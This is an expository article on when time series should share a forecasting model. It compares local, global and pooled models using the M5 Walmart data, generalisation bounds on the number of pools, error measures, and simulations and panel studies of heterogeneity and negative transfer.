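# Which time series should share a forecasting model: fixed hierarchies, data-driven groups and the cost of complexity

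## What it means for time series to share a model

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as one store's daily unit sales of one product. Retailers, power companies and carmakers forecast thousands of series at once, and they can fit a separate model to each series, one model to all of them, or one model to each group. Sharing a model across series gives it more data, which matters because a single series is often short and noisy, but it also imposes one rule on series that may follow different ones.

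*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the sales data that Walmart released for the M5 forecasting competition, which cover 3,049 products in 10 stores, or 30,490 daily series of up to 1,969 days each. A forecaster could fit a *local model*, which learns from only one series, to each of them and would then have 30,490 models. A *global model* is a single forecasting function that learns from all the series in a set and forecasts each of them. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes the global approach as the usual one when a company has to forecast very many products.

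Grouping the series is an option between these two. A *pool* is a group of series whose data the forecaster combines to train one shared model, and a *partition* divides the whole set into pools so that each series is in exactly one. Partitioning Walmart's series by store gives ten pools of 3,049 series each. Partitioning them by product department gives seven pools, and partitioning by both store and department gives 70.

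### From several series to one regression

Pooling mostly involves arranging data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, cut each series into rows, a step called lag embedding. Each row holds a few consecutive past values, called lags, and the value that came next, called the target. They then stack the rows from every series into one table and fit an ordinary regression to it.

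Suppose product A sells 50, 75, 125, 150 and 100 units in five weeks, and product B sells 2, 3, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 100 and 4. Dividing each series by its own average puts both on the same scale, and with a single lag each product yields four rows:

| Product | Previous week (scaled) | Target week (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| A | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| A | 1.50 | 1.00 |
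| B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Least squares on all eight rows gives the shared function target = 0.875 + 0.25 × previous week. Separate fits to each product's four rows give 0.825 + 0.30 × previous week for A and 0.925 + 0.20 × previous week for B. If A now sells 120 units in week six and B sells 2, the forecaster divides these sales by 100 and 4 respectively, applies the shared function, and multiplies the results by the same numbers. The forecasts for week seven are 117.5 and 4.0 units, against 118.5 and 4.1 from the local models. The forecasts are close because the two products behave similarly. Had B sold 2, 6, 5, 3 and 4 units instead, its own slope would have been −0.30 and the shared slope exactly zero, so the shared model's forecasts would not have depended on the previous week's sales for either product.

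The rescaling matters because, on the raw numbers, A's rows form a cluster of high values and B's a cluster near zero, and least squares draws a line from one cluster to the other: target = 10.9 + 0.916 × previous week. After a week in which B sold 4 units, that line forecasts 14.5, though B has never sold more than 6. The divisor need not be the average. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use the typical size of a series' past one-step changes, while Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, normalise each series, take logarithms, then normalise again within each window of lags.

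With 28 daily lags and the 1,913 days of sales that M5 competitors first received, one full-length Walmart series gives 1,885 rows. All 30,490 series together would give about 57 million rows, but the actual number is somewhat lower because many products went on sale late.

A table of that size can support a model more flexible than a straight line, and many retail forecasters use gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts rows into groups by thresholds on the input columns and assigns one prediction to each group. Google's *Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* explains that boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the sum of the trees so far and scaling it down before adding it. Ke et al. (2017), in *LightGBM*, report that their implementation trains up to 20 times faster than conventional boosting at almost the same accuracy. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in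 *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared LightGBM with newer neural and pretrained models on four retailers' public data and found it was still among the most accurate for products in the training set.

*Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that multiplying an input column by a constant does not change a tree model's solution. Dividing each series by its own average, however, does change what a pooled tree model learns, because it divides A's rows by 100 and B's by 4. LightGBM also has no information about which series a row came from unless the forecaster adds a column with a product or store label.

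### The range from local to global

Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat the local and global approaches as two ends of one range. With K series, the finest partition has K pools of one series each, so fitting one model per pool gives a local model for each series. The coarsest partition has a single pool and gives the global model. All other partitions have between 2 and K − 1 pools.

Both main ways to choose pools fall in the middle of this range. *Fixed hierarchical pooling* uses an existing classification, such as store, category or market. *Data-driven partitioning* uses an algorithm to choose the pools from the series themselves or from forecast errors. Two partitions with the same number of pools can group the series very differently. For example, ten stores and ten clusters of products with similar seasonal patterns are equally far along the range but may have almost no pools in common.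 An algorithm cannot try every partition of a large set of series, because the number of partitions grows too quickly. Three series can be partitioned in 5 ways, ten series in 115,975 ways, and 30,490 series in too many ways for any search to cover.

### Multivariate models and reconciliation

Products that share a model share its coefficients, but one product's sales are not an input to another's forecast. In the example above, B's history affects A's forecast only through the two coefficients, 0.875 and 0.25. Once the forecaster has fixed those, B could have sold 2 units or 200 last week and A's forecast would still be 117.5. A multivariate model can use other products' sales as inputs. A vector autoregression, the textbook case, would forecast A from last week's sales of both A and B, with a coefficient for each.

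Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) stress in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that local and global models differ in how the forecaster estimates their parameters, and that this distinction implies nothing about dependence between series. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), a study of electricity demand, notes that to the user, a global model is indistinguishable from a local one at forecasting time. It also distinguishes global models from foundation models, which developers train in advance on large outside collections of series.

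Reconciliation is a separate step that adjusts forecasts after the models have produced them, so that the parts add up to the total. Suppose a retailer forecasts sales of 40 units of a product in one store, 55 in the other, and 100 for the two together. Without reconciliation, a planner who orders by store and a planner who orders for the chain will work from different numbers. Another way to make the forecasts add up is to forecast only the most detailed series and sum them, as Iyer and Dabbeeru do. Reconciliation is easy to confuse with pooling because the same store-and-department tree can define which series train together and which forecasts must add up. But a forecaster can pool by store and never reconcile, or reconcile the output of purely local models.

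### Complexity and partial pooling

"Complexity" has at least three meanings in this literature.

*Capacity*, the statistical one, is how many different functions a model, or a set of models, could fit. If a local method picks one of three candidate functions for each product's series, it has 9 possible outcomes for two products and 3 to the power K for K products. A global method with the same three candidates has 3 possible outcomes for any number of products. Capacity affects how far accuracy on past data carries over to new data, which the next section covers.

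*Model count* is the number of separate models to train, store and monitor. In *Automobile demand forecasting*, Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025) forecast orders for a German premium carmaker. They penalise model count when choosing pools and call this penalty "computational complexity", although it counts models rather than computing time.

*Computing cost* is the time or money spent on the machines. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues divide it into the cost of experimenting to find a good model, of training it, and of producing forecasts from it. Common local methods re-estimate their parameters for every forecast, so their training and forecasting costs are combined, whereas a company can train a global model once a month and use it daily. Computing cost does not necessarily rise with the number of models. If a table is split into ten pools with one model each, the total number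 of rows stays the same, so total training time may barely change.

The ambiguity of "partial pooling" is more troublesome because both senses describe a compromise between local and global models. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) uses the term to mean training on subgroups. It fits LightGBM models to pools at three levels of the data and averages the forecasts. All series within a pool share the same function.

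Statisticians more often mean shrinkage. Each series keeps its own parameters, and the method pulls them towards a common mean, typically by

estimate for series i = w × (local estimate) + (1 − w) × (group mean),

where w lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data on series i. With w = 0.5, the slopes of 0.30 and 0.20 for A and B would become 0.275 and 0.225. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) works in this tradition, also known as credibility or empirical Bayes, for products that sell only now and then. It uses groups as well, but the members of a group share a prior distribution for their parameters and not the parameters themselves. The clearest usage is to keep "pool" for series that train one model together and to call the other thing shrinkage.

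### Measures of forecast error

Comparing pools across products as different as A and B requires an error measure that does not depend on sales volume. Suppose A sells 110 units in week seven and B sells 3. The shared function's forecasts are then off by 7.5 units for A and 1 unit for B.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE (mean absolute scaled error) | Mean absolute forecast error ÷ mean absolute week-to-week change in the training data | 0.20 | 0.67 |
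| RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error) | Square root of: mean squared forecast error ÷ mean squared week-to-week change in the training data | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| WMAPE (weighted mean absolute percentage error) | Total absolute error ÷ total actual volume | 6.8% | 33.3% |

MASE and RMSSE divide a forecast's error by the typical error, on past data, of a naive method that predicts each value will equal the one before it. A score below 1 therefore means the forecast's error is smaller than the naive method's typical one-step error. This standard is hard to meet when forecasting several weeks ahead.

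WMAPE depends on whether it is computed over all products together or for each product and then averaged. Here the first method gives 8.5 ÷ 113, or 7.5%, which almost entirely reflects A's error, and the second gives 20%. A partition that helps slow sellers and slightly hurts fast ones can improve the second figure while worsening the first.

An ordinary percentage error divides by actual sales in each period, so it is undefined when nothing sells. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) therefore uses the volume-weighted version on the Walmart data. This avoids dividing by zero but still uses absolute errors, which are lowest for forecasts near the median. If a product sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 units over five days, forecasting zero every day gives a total absolute error of 5, while forecasting the true average of 1 gives 8. The total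 squared error is 25 for the zero forecast and 20 for the average. Makridakis and colleagues chose RMSSE, which uses squared errors, because a retailer needs the average and not the median. On sparse series, a low MASE or WMAPE may partly reflect forecasts that are too low.

Some forecasters predict quantiles as well as a single value. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the level that sales are expected to stay below nine times in ten. Pinball loss scores quantile forecasts. For quantile q, each unit by which sales exceed the forecast adds q to the loss, and each unit by which they fall short adds 1 − q. A 90% quantile forecast of 6 units gives a loss of 1.8 if sales are 8 and 0.2 if they are 4. Nahrendorf and colleagues divide the loss by the series' average past change, as in MASE, and average it over nine quantiles from 0.5% to 99.5%.

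### Training, validation and test periods

Forecasters split their data by date into three periods. They fit models on the training period, use the validation period to choose between models or pools, and measure accuracy on the test period, which should not influence the fitting or the choice. In M5, the training period ran from 29 January 2011 to 24 April 2016. The next 28 days were the validation period, and the 28 days after that, ending on 19 June 2016, were the test period.

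A single four-week window gives little evidence for choosing between forecasts. In M5, 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the organisers' best benchmark with the forecasts they had selected for the final ranking, but 672 would have done so if every team had selected its best submission. Makridakis and colleagues say the difference was probably due to misleading validation scores. Forecasters usually address this problem with a rolling origin, moving the cut-off date forward several times and averaging the errors. Nahrendorf and colleagues choose their pools on rolling validation windows, then test on seven windows in a later year, retraining each time.

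Keeping test data separate matters more when the pools are also chosen from data. If an algorithm groups products using sales from the test period, the groups already reflect some of the values the model is meant to forecast. Even without that mistake, when several hundred candidate partitions are compared on a short validation period, the best one will owe some of its lead to chance. A partition by store avoids this problem if it is fixed before anyone looks at the errors.

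## How the number of pools affects forecast error in theory

Splitting a set of series into more pools lets each model fit its own series more closely but leaves it less data to learn from. Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that one global function can in principle give the same forecasts as any collection of local models. They also derived an upper limit on how much worse forecasts are likely to be on new data than on past data, and this limit rises with the number of pools.

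### Why one function can match many local models

Suppose a forecaster fits a local model to each of K series. A global function can reproduce all K forecasts by working as a lookup table that takes the full history of any series and returns the local forecast for that series. The table would fail only if two series had identical histories but different forecasts. This cannot happen, because a local method fits the same function whenever it receives the same data. The result therefore holds however different the series are.

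This guarantee does not hold for regression in general. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting ice-cream sales and umbrella sales from temperature. On a day of 25 degrees a shop might sell 200 ice creams and 5 umbrellas, and no single function of temperature can return both numbers. In forecasting, the input is the series' own past, and ice cream and umbrellas have different past sales. If the forecaster uses past sales as an input along with temperature, one function can predict sales of both products.

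The result shows only that a suitable global function exists. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) points out that the proof gives no way to construct it. A lookup table would also be useless for any history it does not contain.

### Why a global model may need more lags

The lookup table uses complete histories, whereas most pooled models use only the latest lags. Two series can have the same recent values but need different forecasts.

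Products A and B from the previous section show how this happens. Suppose each sells half its average in week six. The local one-lag models forecast 0.975 times the product's average for A and 1.025 times for B. A global one-lag function receives the same input for both products, 0.50, so it must return the same forecast, which is 1.00 for the function fitted earlier. Adding a second lag would still give both products the same inputs, because both sold exactly their average in week five. In week four, however, A sold 1.50 times its average and B sold 1.25 times its own, so a function of three lags could return both local forecasts.

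Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, proved a statistical version of this. They assume that each series follows its own rule, which links the next value to the last r values and adds random noise. A local model has to learn one rule. A global model has to work out from its input which rule applies, and then apply it. With a window of at least r lags, its lowest possible expected squared error is

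noise variance + average variance of the forecasts across the rules that could have produced the window.

The global model needs more than r lags to reduce its error to the noise variance if the last r values leave any uncertainty that affects the forecast.

In a simulation, Butera and colleagues generated 1,000 series, each with its own nonlinear rule based on the previous two values. Local neural networks came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two values, but the global network needed a much longer window. They also tested two foundation models, Moirai2 and TimerXL, on traffic, energy and climate data. They gave each model the latest 24 values plus an older segment that ended two weeks before those values began. On most datasets, lengthening the older segment reduced the error in much the same way as lengthening the recent window. Values that old should be of little direct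 use in predicting the next day, so the models were probably using them to identify the type of series.

When the series in a pool follow similar rules, there is less doubt about which rule applies, so the pool's model may need fewer lags. How much extra lags reduce accuracy depends on how much data the pool has, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman's second result describes.

### The bound for P pools

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data, E_out, and its error on the data used to fit it, E_in, both averaged over all K series. The derivation assumes that each error lies between 0 and 1 and that each series provides N independent observations, for a total of NK.

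Suppose first that the forecaster picks one function for each pool without looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then implies that E_in falls short of E_out by t or more with probability at most 2 × exp(−2NKt²).

In practice the forecaster looks at the data and picks the functions that fit best, so the limit has to cover every function the forecaster could pick. If each pool's model can be any of |H| functions, P pools offer |H| to the power P combinations. The probability that at least one combination misleads by t or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the forecaster multiplies the limit above by the number of combinations. Setting the result equal to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solving for t gives

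E_out < E_in + √[(P log|H| + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where log is the natural logarithm. With P = 1 this is the bound for a global model, and with P = K it is the bound for local models. Montero-Manso and Hyndman assume for simplicity that all pools contain the same number of series.

The square-root term is a penalty for capacity. It depends only on the number of functions, pools and observations, not on how similar the series are. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations but allows each to come from a different distribution. Similarity affects the bound only through E_in, since one function fits a pool of similar series more closely than a pool of dissimilar ones.

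Suppose there are 1,000 series with 100 independent observations each, δ = 0.05, and the model is linear with 12 coefficients. A computer normally stores each coefficient in 64 bits, so the model can be any of 2^768 functions, and log|H| is about 532.

| Pools | Series per pool | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (global model) | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 (local models) | 1 | 1.63 |

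No error can exceed 1, so the bound for the local models gives no information. Each series would need about 270 independent observations before the local penalty fell below 1.

The penalty depends almost entirely on the number of series per pool. Ten pools of 100 series have practically the same penalty as 100 pools of 100 series, so a retailer with ten times as many products can use ten times as many pools with almost no extra penalty.

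For a given penalty, a forecaster can either use more pools or give each model more coefficients. One model with 120 coefficients has the same penalty as ten models with 12 each, and a global model could have 12,000 coefficients before its penalty reached that of the 1,000 local models. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that a forecaster can give a global model far more lags, or nonlinear terms, than would be safe for a single series.

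### What the bound assumes

The numbers in the table are far too pessimistic to use as a rule for choosing pools. Going from one pool to ten raises the penalty by 0.11, so ten pools have the better bound only if they lower the in-sample error by more than that. On sMAPE, a percentage error that runs from 0 to 200, 0.11 corresponds to 22 points. Most models that Godahewa and colleagues tested on monthly data from the M4 forecasting competition had a total error of only 13 to 15 points. With errors of that size and 1,000 series, the global model would have the better bound whatever the partition.

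One reason is that the calculation treats every 64-bit setting of the coefficients as a different function, although most of them give nearly identical forecasts. Another is that the bound must hold for the worst possible distribution of errors. *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that related worst-case bounds often require more training data than models need in practice. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe choosing the method with the better bound as a heuristic, and say that a better bound does not guarantee a lower error on new data.

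N is also smaller than the length of the series, because successive observations resemble each other. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8 that fades steadily with distance, about 900 observations are needed to estimate the average as precisely as 100 independent ones. The N of 100 in the example could therefore represent two and a half years of daily sales. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) notes that two datasets of equal length can hold different amounts of information if the dependence in one is stronger. Montero-Manso and Hyndman leave N unspecified because it is the same for local and global models of the same series.

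Retail series are less likely to be independent, because products in one store are affected by the same holidays, weather and promotions. If 1,000 products carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the global model's penalty would rise from 0.05 to 0.16. Montero-Manso and Hyndman accept that a global model loses its guaranteed advantage when the series depend heavily on each other.

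The bound also concerns the average error over the whole set. With the same candidate functions, a local model has the better bound for any single series, because its function is chosen to fit that series alone, whereas a global model uses one function for all of them. A global model can therefore lower the average error while making the forecasts for some series worse.

### The price of choosing pools from the data

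The bound applies to a partition that the forecaster fixes before looking at the data, such as one by store. Montero-Manso and Hyndman left data-driven partitioning out of their analysis. They argued that a set of series has so many possible partitions that a worst-case bound covering any clustering algorithm would be "vacuous". Nahrendorf and colleagues cite their work to support learning the partition from data, but the bound does not establish this.

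The same counting argument does give a usable figure if the forecaster sets the number of pools in advance. An algorithm can put each of the K series in any of P pools, so there are P to the power K possible assignments. Multiplying these by the possible choices of functions adds K log P inside the square root:

E_out < E_in + √[(P log|H| + K log P + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

For ten pools in the worked example, P log|H| is 5,323 and K log P is 2,303. The penalty rises from 0.16 for a fixed partition to 0.20, so the bound is still informative.

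The extra cost behaves differently as the data grow. Dividing K log P by 2NK leaves log P ÷ 2N, which does not contain K. Each additional series brings more observations for fitting the shared coefficients, but it also brings another assignment to make, and the algorithm has only that series' own history to guide it. The table gives the penalty for ten pools:

| | 1,000 series, N = 100 | 100,000 series, N = 100 | 1,000 series, N = 400 |
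|---|---|---|---|
| Pools fixed in advance | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Series assigned from the data | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Having 100 times as many series cuts the penalty for fixed pools by 90%, but it cuts the penalty for data-driven pools by less than half. Only longer series reduce the part of the penalty that comes from assigning series to pools.

The rise from 0.16 to 0.20 probably understates how much data-driven assignment adds to the penalty, because counting 64 bits per coefficient overstates the coefficients' capacity. If 10 bits per coefficient were enough to distinguish the functions that matter, the penalty would be 0.06 for ten fixed pools and 0.13 with data-driven assignment, about twice as high.

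Choosing from a short list of partitions adds much less to the penalty. If the forecaster writes down 500 partitions into ten pools before seeing the data and then uses the errors to choose among them, the extra amount inside the root is log 500, or 6.2, instead of 2,303, and the penalty stays at 0.16.

*Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound of the same form for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, train a model together while their data stay on the devices. The paper's method sorts clients into clusters and trains one model per cluster, so clients correspond to series and clusters to pools. The proof also involves the same P to the power K assignments. In the notation used here, the term that accounts for them is 2√(log(2P/δ) / N), which again does not shrink as clients join.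 The bound's constants are looser, and in the worked example this term alone would be 0.49.

Mansour and colleagues draw two conditions from their bound. The average client should have many more examples than the logarithm of the number of clusters, and the average cluster should have many more examples than the capacity of the model. The first condition is mild because going from 10 clusters to 100 only doubles the logarithm. In a simulation with 100 clients that fell naturally into four clusters, the test loss dropped from 3.4 with one cluster to 2.7 with four, and a fifth cluster did not reduce it further.

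The assignment term is more than an artefact of a crude count. *Learning Multiple Tasks using Shared Hypotheses*, by Crammer and Mansour, had earlier given a similar bound for classification tasks that share a small set of models. It also proved that for some types of model, capacity grows at least as fast as K log P if the individual models are flexible enough. *Range Penalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for federated regression, where the term for identifying the clusters grows in proportion to the number of clients even if the number of clusters stays constant.

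Crammer and Mansour's simulations show the effect when data are scarce. They created 200 tasks with six training examples each, and two models were enough to classify every task correctly. Their algorithm had an error of about 5% when allowed two models and about 10% when allowed 14, compared with 30% for a separate model for each task and 50% for one model for all tasks. In another simulation, with 25 examples per task and ten true models, the error was about the same whether they allowed 25 models or 100. There they fitted the models to seven examples from each task and used the other 18 to assign tasks to models, because using the same examples for both had led to over-fitting. Crammer and Mansour were unsure why extra models did harm only in the first simulation, but suggested that the algorithm had left most of them unused in the second.

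### Experiments on competition data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested their predictions with deliberately simple models. In one test, they used least squares to fit a single linear function to all 617 monthly series from M1, a forecasting competition with 1980s data on subjects from demographics to the wider economy. They increased the number of lags step by step, and the error fell by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags, when the window first exceeded a full year. At about 25 lags, the global function became more accurate than every local method in the comparison (automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Theta method). It had 25 coefficients, compared with about 1,600 across all the ARIMA models.

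More lags also helped on most of their other datasets, with two exceptions that matter for retailers. Adding lags made the global model less accurate on weekly profits of individual products at a retail chain and on monthly sales of car parts, both of which contain many zeros. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had no good explanation for this. Global models with very few lags still beat the local methods on both datasets by a wide margin.

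They also compared in-sample and out-of-sample errors for one-step forecasts on M1, M3, M4 and a set of tourism series. The local methods generally fitted past data better than the global models, but their errors rose more on new data. The global linear model had the smallest generalisation gap, and even a global neural network with thousands of parameters had a smaller gap than the local methods. These results match the theory, in which a collection of simple local models has more capacity than one complicated global model, and suggest that the local models' main weakness was over-fitting.

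In their most surprising experiment, they divided the 48,000 monthly M4 series at random into ten groups of 4,800 and fitted a separate linear function to each. Together, the ten functions forecast more accurately than one function for all the series, and also beat the local methods. Twenty lags were enough for a good result. Random splits helped on most of the M1, M3, M4 and tourism datasets, though by varying amounts.

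Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute the result to under-fitting, meaning that the single linear function was too simple to follow even the past data closely. With 20 lags, it has 20 coefficients for 48,000 series, while ten functions have 200 in total. Splitting the series into groups cannot raise the in-sample squared error of a least-squares fit, because every group could keep the old coefficients. With so many series, the extra coefficients also add little to the penalty, which would rise only from 0.01 to 0.03 if each series had 100 independent observations.

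This explanation is incomplete, because random groups of 4,800 series contain nearly the same mixture of patterns. Their best coefficients should therefore be nearly the same, and 180 extra coefficients may not reduce the in-sample error by much. Another possible explanation is that a few extreme series distort the shared coefficients, and splitting the set limits the effect of each to a tenth of the series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman did not test this.

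A later comparison by Godahewa and colleagues found almost no benefit from random groups when they fitted linear global models to eight datasets. On seven of them, the groups changed the sMAPE by no more than 0.06 points, and on M4 Monthly it was 13.77 with and without them. The M4 models were already separate for each of six subject areas, such as finance and industry, so they may have been less under-fitted to begin with, but that cannot explain the lack of improvement on datasets without such a division. For recurrent neural networks, which are more flexible than linear functions, random groups raised the M4 error from 14.21 to 14.79. The theory predicts this when a model already has enough capacity and a split mainly reduces its training data.

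Series in a random group are on average no more alike than those in the full set, so any gain from a random split over a single model cannot come from greater similarity. Montero-Manso and Hyndman took this as evidence that similarity does not cause global models' good performance, although forecasters had often recommended such models only for similar series. The experiment shows that a split can help without greater similarity, but similarity may also help. When Godahewa and colleagues grouped the M4 series by statistical features, the linear models' error fell from 13.77 to 13.30, a reduction that random groups had not achieved.

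A method that groups similar series may therefore beat a single global model because the grouped series are similar, because the method has more capacity, or both. Comparing it with the same number of random groups, of the same sizes, separates the two effects. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) uses random groups as a benchmark for this reason. When partitions are fixed in advance and have equally large pools, the penalty in the bound is the same, so their bounds can differ only in the in-sample error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore define the more "related" of two such partitions as the one with the lower in-sample error. By that definition, whether a set of products belongs together depends on the forecasting model and the error measure as well as on the products.

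## How different series must be before sharing a model hurts

Series are heterogeneous when they differ in the rule linking their past to their future. A shared model compromises between those rules, which introduces bias. Sharing raises the error when this bias adds more error than the extra data removes. Whether it does depends on how much the rules differ, how long the series are and how many coefficients each model has.

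### An example with two kinds of series

A first-order autoregression forecasts each value as a coefficient times the previous value. Suppose 100 series of 50 observations each follow this model, half with a coefficient of 0.3 and half with 0.7. All have a mean of zero and random noise of the same variance. No model can forecast the noise, so the figures below give only the squared error beyond it, in units of the noise variance.

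A wrong coefficient increases the average squared forecast error by the squared error in the coefficient times the variance of the series. For a local model fitted to T observations, the estimated coefficient has a variance of about (1 − β²) ÷ T, where β is the true value, and the series has a variance of 1 ÷ (1 − β²). Their product is about 1 ÷ T for any β, or 0.020 for 50 observations.

With one pool, least squares gives more weight to series with larger swings. The variance is 1.10 for the 0.3 series and 1.96 for the 0.7 series, so the shared coefficient is

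(0.3 × 1.10 + 0.7 × 1.96) ÷ (1.10 + 1.96) = 0.556.

The extra error is then (0.556 − 0.3)² × 1.10 = 0.072 for the 0.3 series and (0.7 − 0.556)² × 1.96 = 0.041 for the 0.7 series, an average of 0.056. Estimation error adds only about 0.0002, because the pool has 5,000 observations. If the forecaster knows which group each series belongs to and fits a separate model to each group, each model has 2,500 observations and no bias, and the extra error is 1 ÷ 2,500 = 0.0004.

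| Models | Extra error, 0.3 series | Extra error, 0.7 series | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 local models | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| One pool | 0.072 | 0.041 | 0.056 |
| Two correct pools | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The local models beat the single pool, but only by about 3.5% once the noise is included, with a total squared error of 1.020 against 1.056. The order reverses when series are shorter than about 18 observations, because the local models' extra error, 1 ÷ T, then exceeds the pool's 0.056. The crossing point is about 14 observations for the 0.3 series and 25 for the 0.7 series. With 20 observations, therefore, sharing one model would help the 0.7 half of the series and harm the 0.3 half. Machine-learning researchers call that harm *negative transfer*.

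The same calculation for other pairs of coefficients shows how quickly the crossing point moves:

| Coefficients | Extra error of one pool | Length at which local models overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.003 | about 300 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.014 | about 73 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.056 | about 18 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.136 | about 7 |

Halving the gap between the coefficients roughly quadruples the series length needed to justify local models. Weekly series with coefficients of 0.45 and 0.55 would need almost six years of data to justify them.

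These large-sample approximations become unreliable for very short series, where least squares tends to underestimate positive autoregressive coefficients. They also assume that noise is independent across series, forecasts are one step ahead, and every mean is known to be zero. Each additional coefficient in a local model adds about 1 ÷ T to the error, so a local model with 12 lags would have an extra error of 0.24 at 50 observations and would need more than 200 observations to overtake the pool. The figure for two pools excludes the error added by having to work out which series belongs in which pool.

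### The general result for linear models

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, derived this trade-off for linear regressions with any number of predictors. Economists call a set of series observed over the same periods a panel. With many series, the squared error of one pooled model differs from that of the local models by the proportion

(Δ − h ÷ T) ÷ (σ² + h ÷ T),

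where σ² is the average noise variance, h ÷ T is the local models' estimation error and Δ is the cost of ignoring heterogeneity. In the example, h is 1 and Δ is 0.056, which gives the 3.5% above. Longer series shrink h ÷ T towards zero, but neither longer series nor more of them shrink Δ. If the series differ at all, local models of this kind are therefore at least as accurate on average once the series are long enough.

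h depends on current conditions as well as on the model. For a local model with an intercept and one outside predictor, the estimation error is about 1 ÷ T when the predictor is at its average, 2 ÷ T when it is one standard deviation away and 10 ÷ T when it is three away. A local model fitted to 50 ordinary weeks may therefore forecast another ordinary week adequately but an exceptional one poorly.

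Δ depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their spread. In autoregressions, series with higher coefficients also have higher variances, so they get more weight in the shared coefficient. In the example, this raised it from 0.5 to 0.556. Pesaran and colleagues calculate Δ for coefficients spread evenly over a range of 1. It is 0.117 when their average is 0.3 and 0.328 when the average is just under 0.5, because the most persistent series then have coefficients close to 1 and very large variances. Scaling every series to the same variance removes the unequal weights but not the bias. In the example, it would move the shared coefficient to 0.50 and slightly raise the average loss from sharing, to 0.061.

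A forecaster can also average the local and pooled forecasts. If their extra errors are unrelated, the best weight on the local forecast is Δ ÷ (Δ + h ÷ T). In the example, this weight is 0.74 and lowers the extra error to 0.015, which is less than that of either forecast alone but far more than that of the two correct pools.

Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods, along with empirical Bayes shrinkage towards the average coefficients, on simulated panels of 100 series in which each value depended on the previous one and on another predictor. The table gives squared error relative to local models for forecasts made when the predictors were one standard deviation from their averages. Figures below 1 are improvements.

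| Differences between series | Pooled, T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Empirical Bayes, T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Autoregressive coefficients spread over 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Autoregressive coefficients spread over 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the lower two rows the intercepts and the effect of the other predictor varied too. Full pooling clearly helped only at 20 observations, and not even there when the series differed most. When only the intercepts differed, sharing the slopes and giving each series its own intercept worked better. The random-effects version, which treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution, had a relative error of 0.73 at 20 observations and 0.97 at 100. Dividing each series by its own average before fitting serves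 a similar purpose.

### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues then forecast two sets of real data. The first is quarterly changes in real house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, which they predicted from past changes in the area itself, nearby areas, the region and the country. The second is monthly inflation for 187 components of the US consumer price index. In both cases they refitted the models on the latest 60 observations and forecast one period ahead. The columns headed "worst" give the share of series for which a method had the highest error of the eight compared.

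| Method | House prices: relative squared error | Areas where it beat local | Worst | Consumer prices: relative squared error | Components where it beat local | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.00 | – | 57% | 1.00 | – | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 16% | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Average of local and pooled | 0.92 | 94% | 0% | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |

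On consumer prices, the pooled model reduced the average squared error by 12% but made the forecasts worse for 56% of the components, a negative transfer that the average alone does not show. The average gives most weight to the most volatile components, so large gains on a few of them can outweigh small losses on many others. In tests on each component separately, the pooled model was significantly more accurate than the local one for 35 components and significantly less accurate for 60.

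The house-price results also changed with conditions, in the direction the theory predicts. The pooled model's squared error was 8% lower than the local models' over the whole test, but 16% higher in periods when the predictors implied a forecast close to the local model's usual one.

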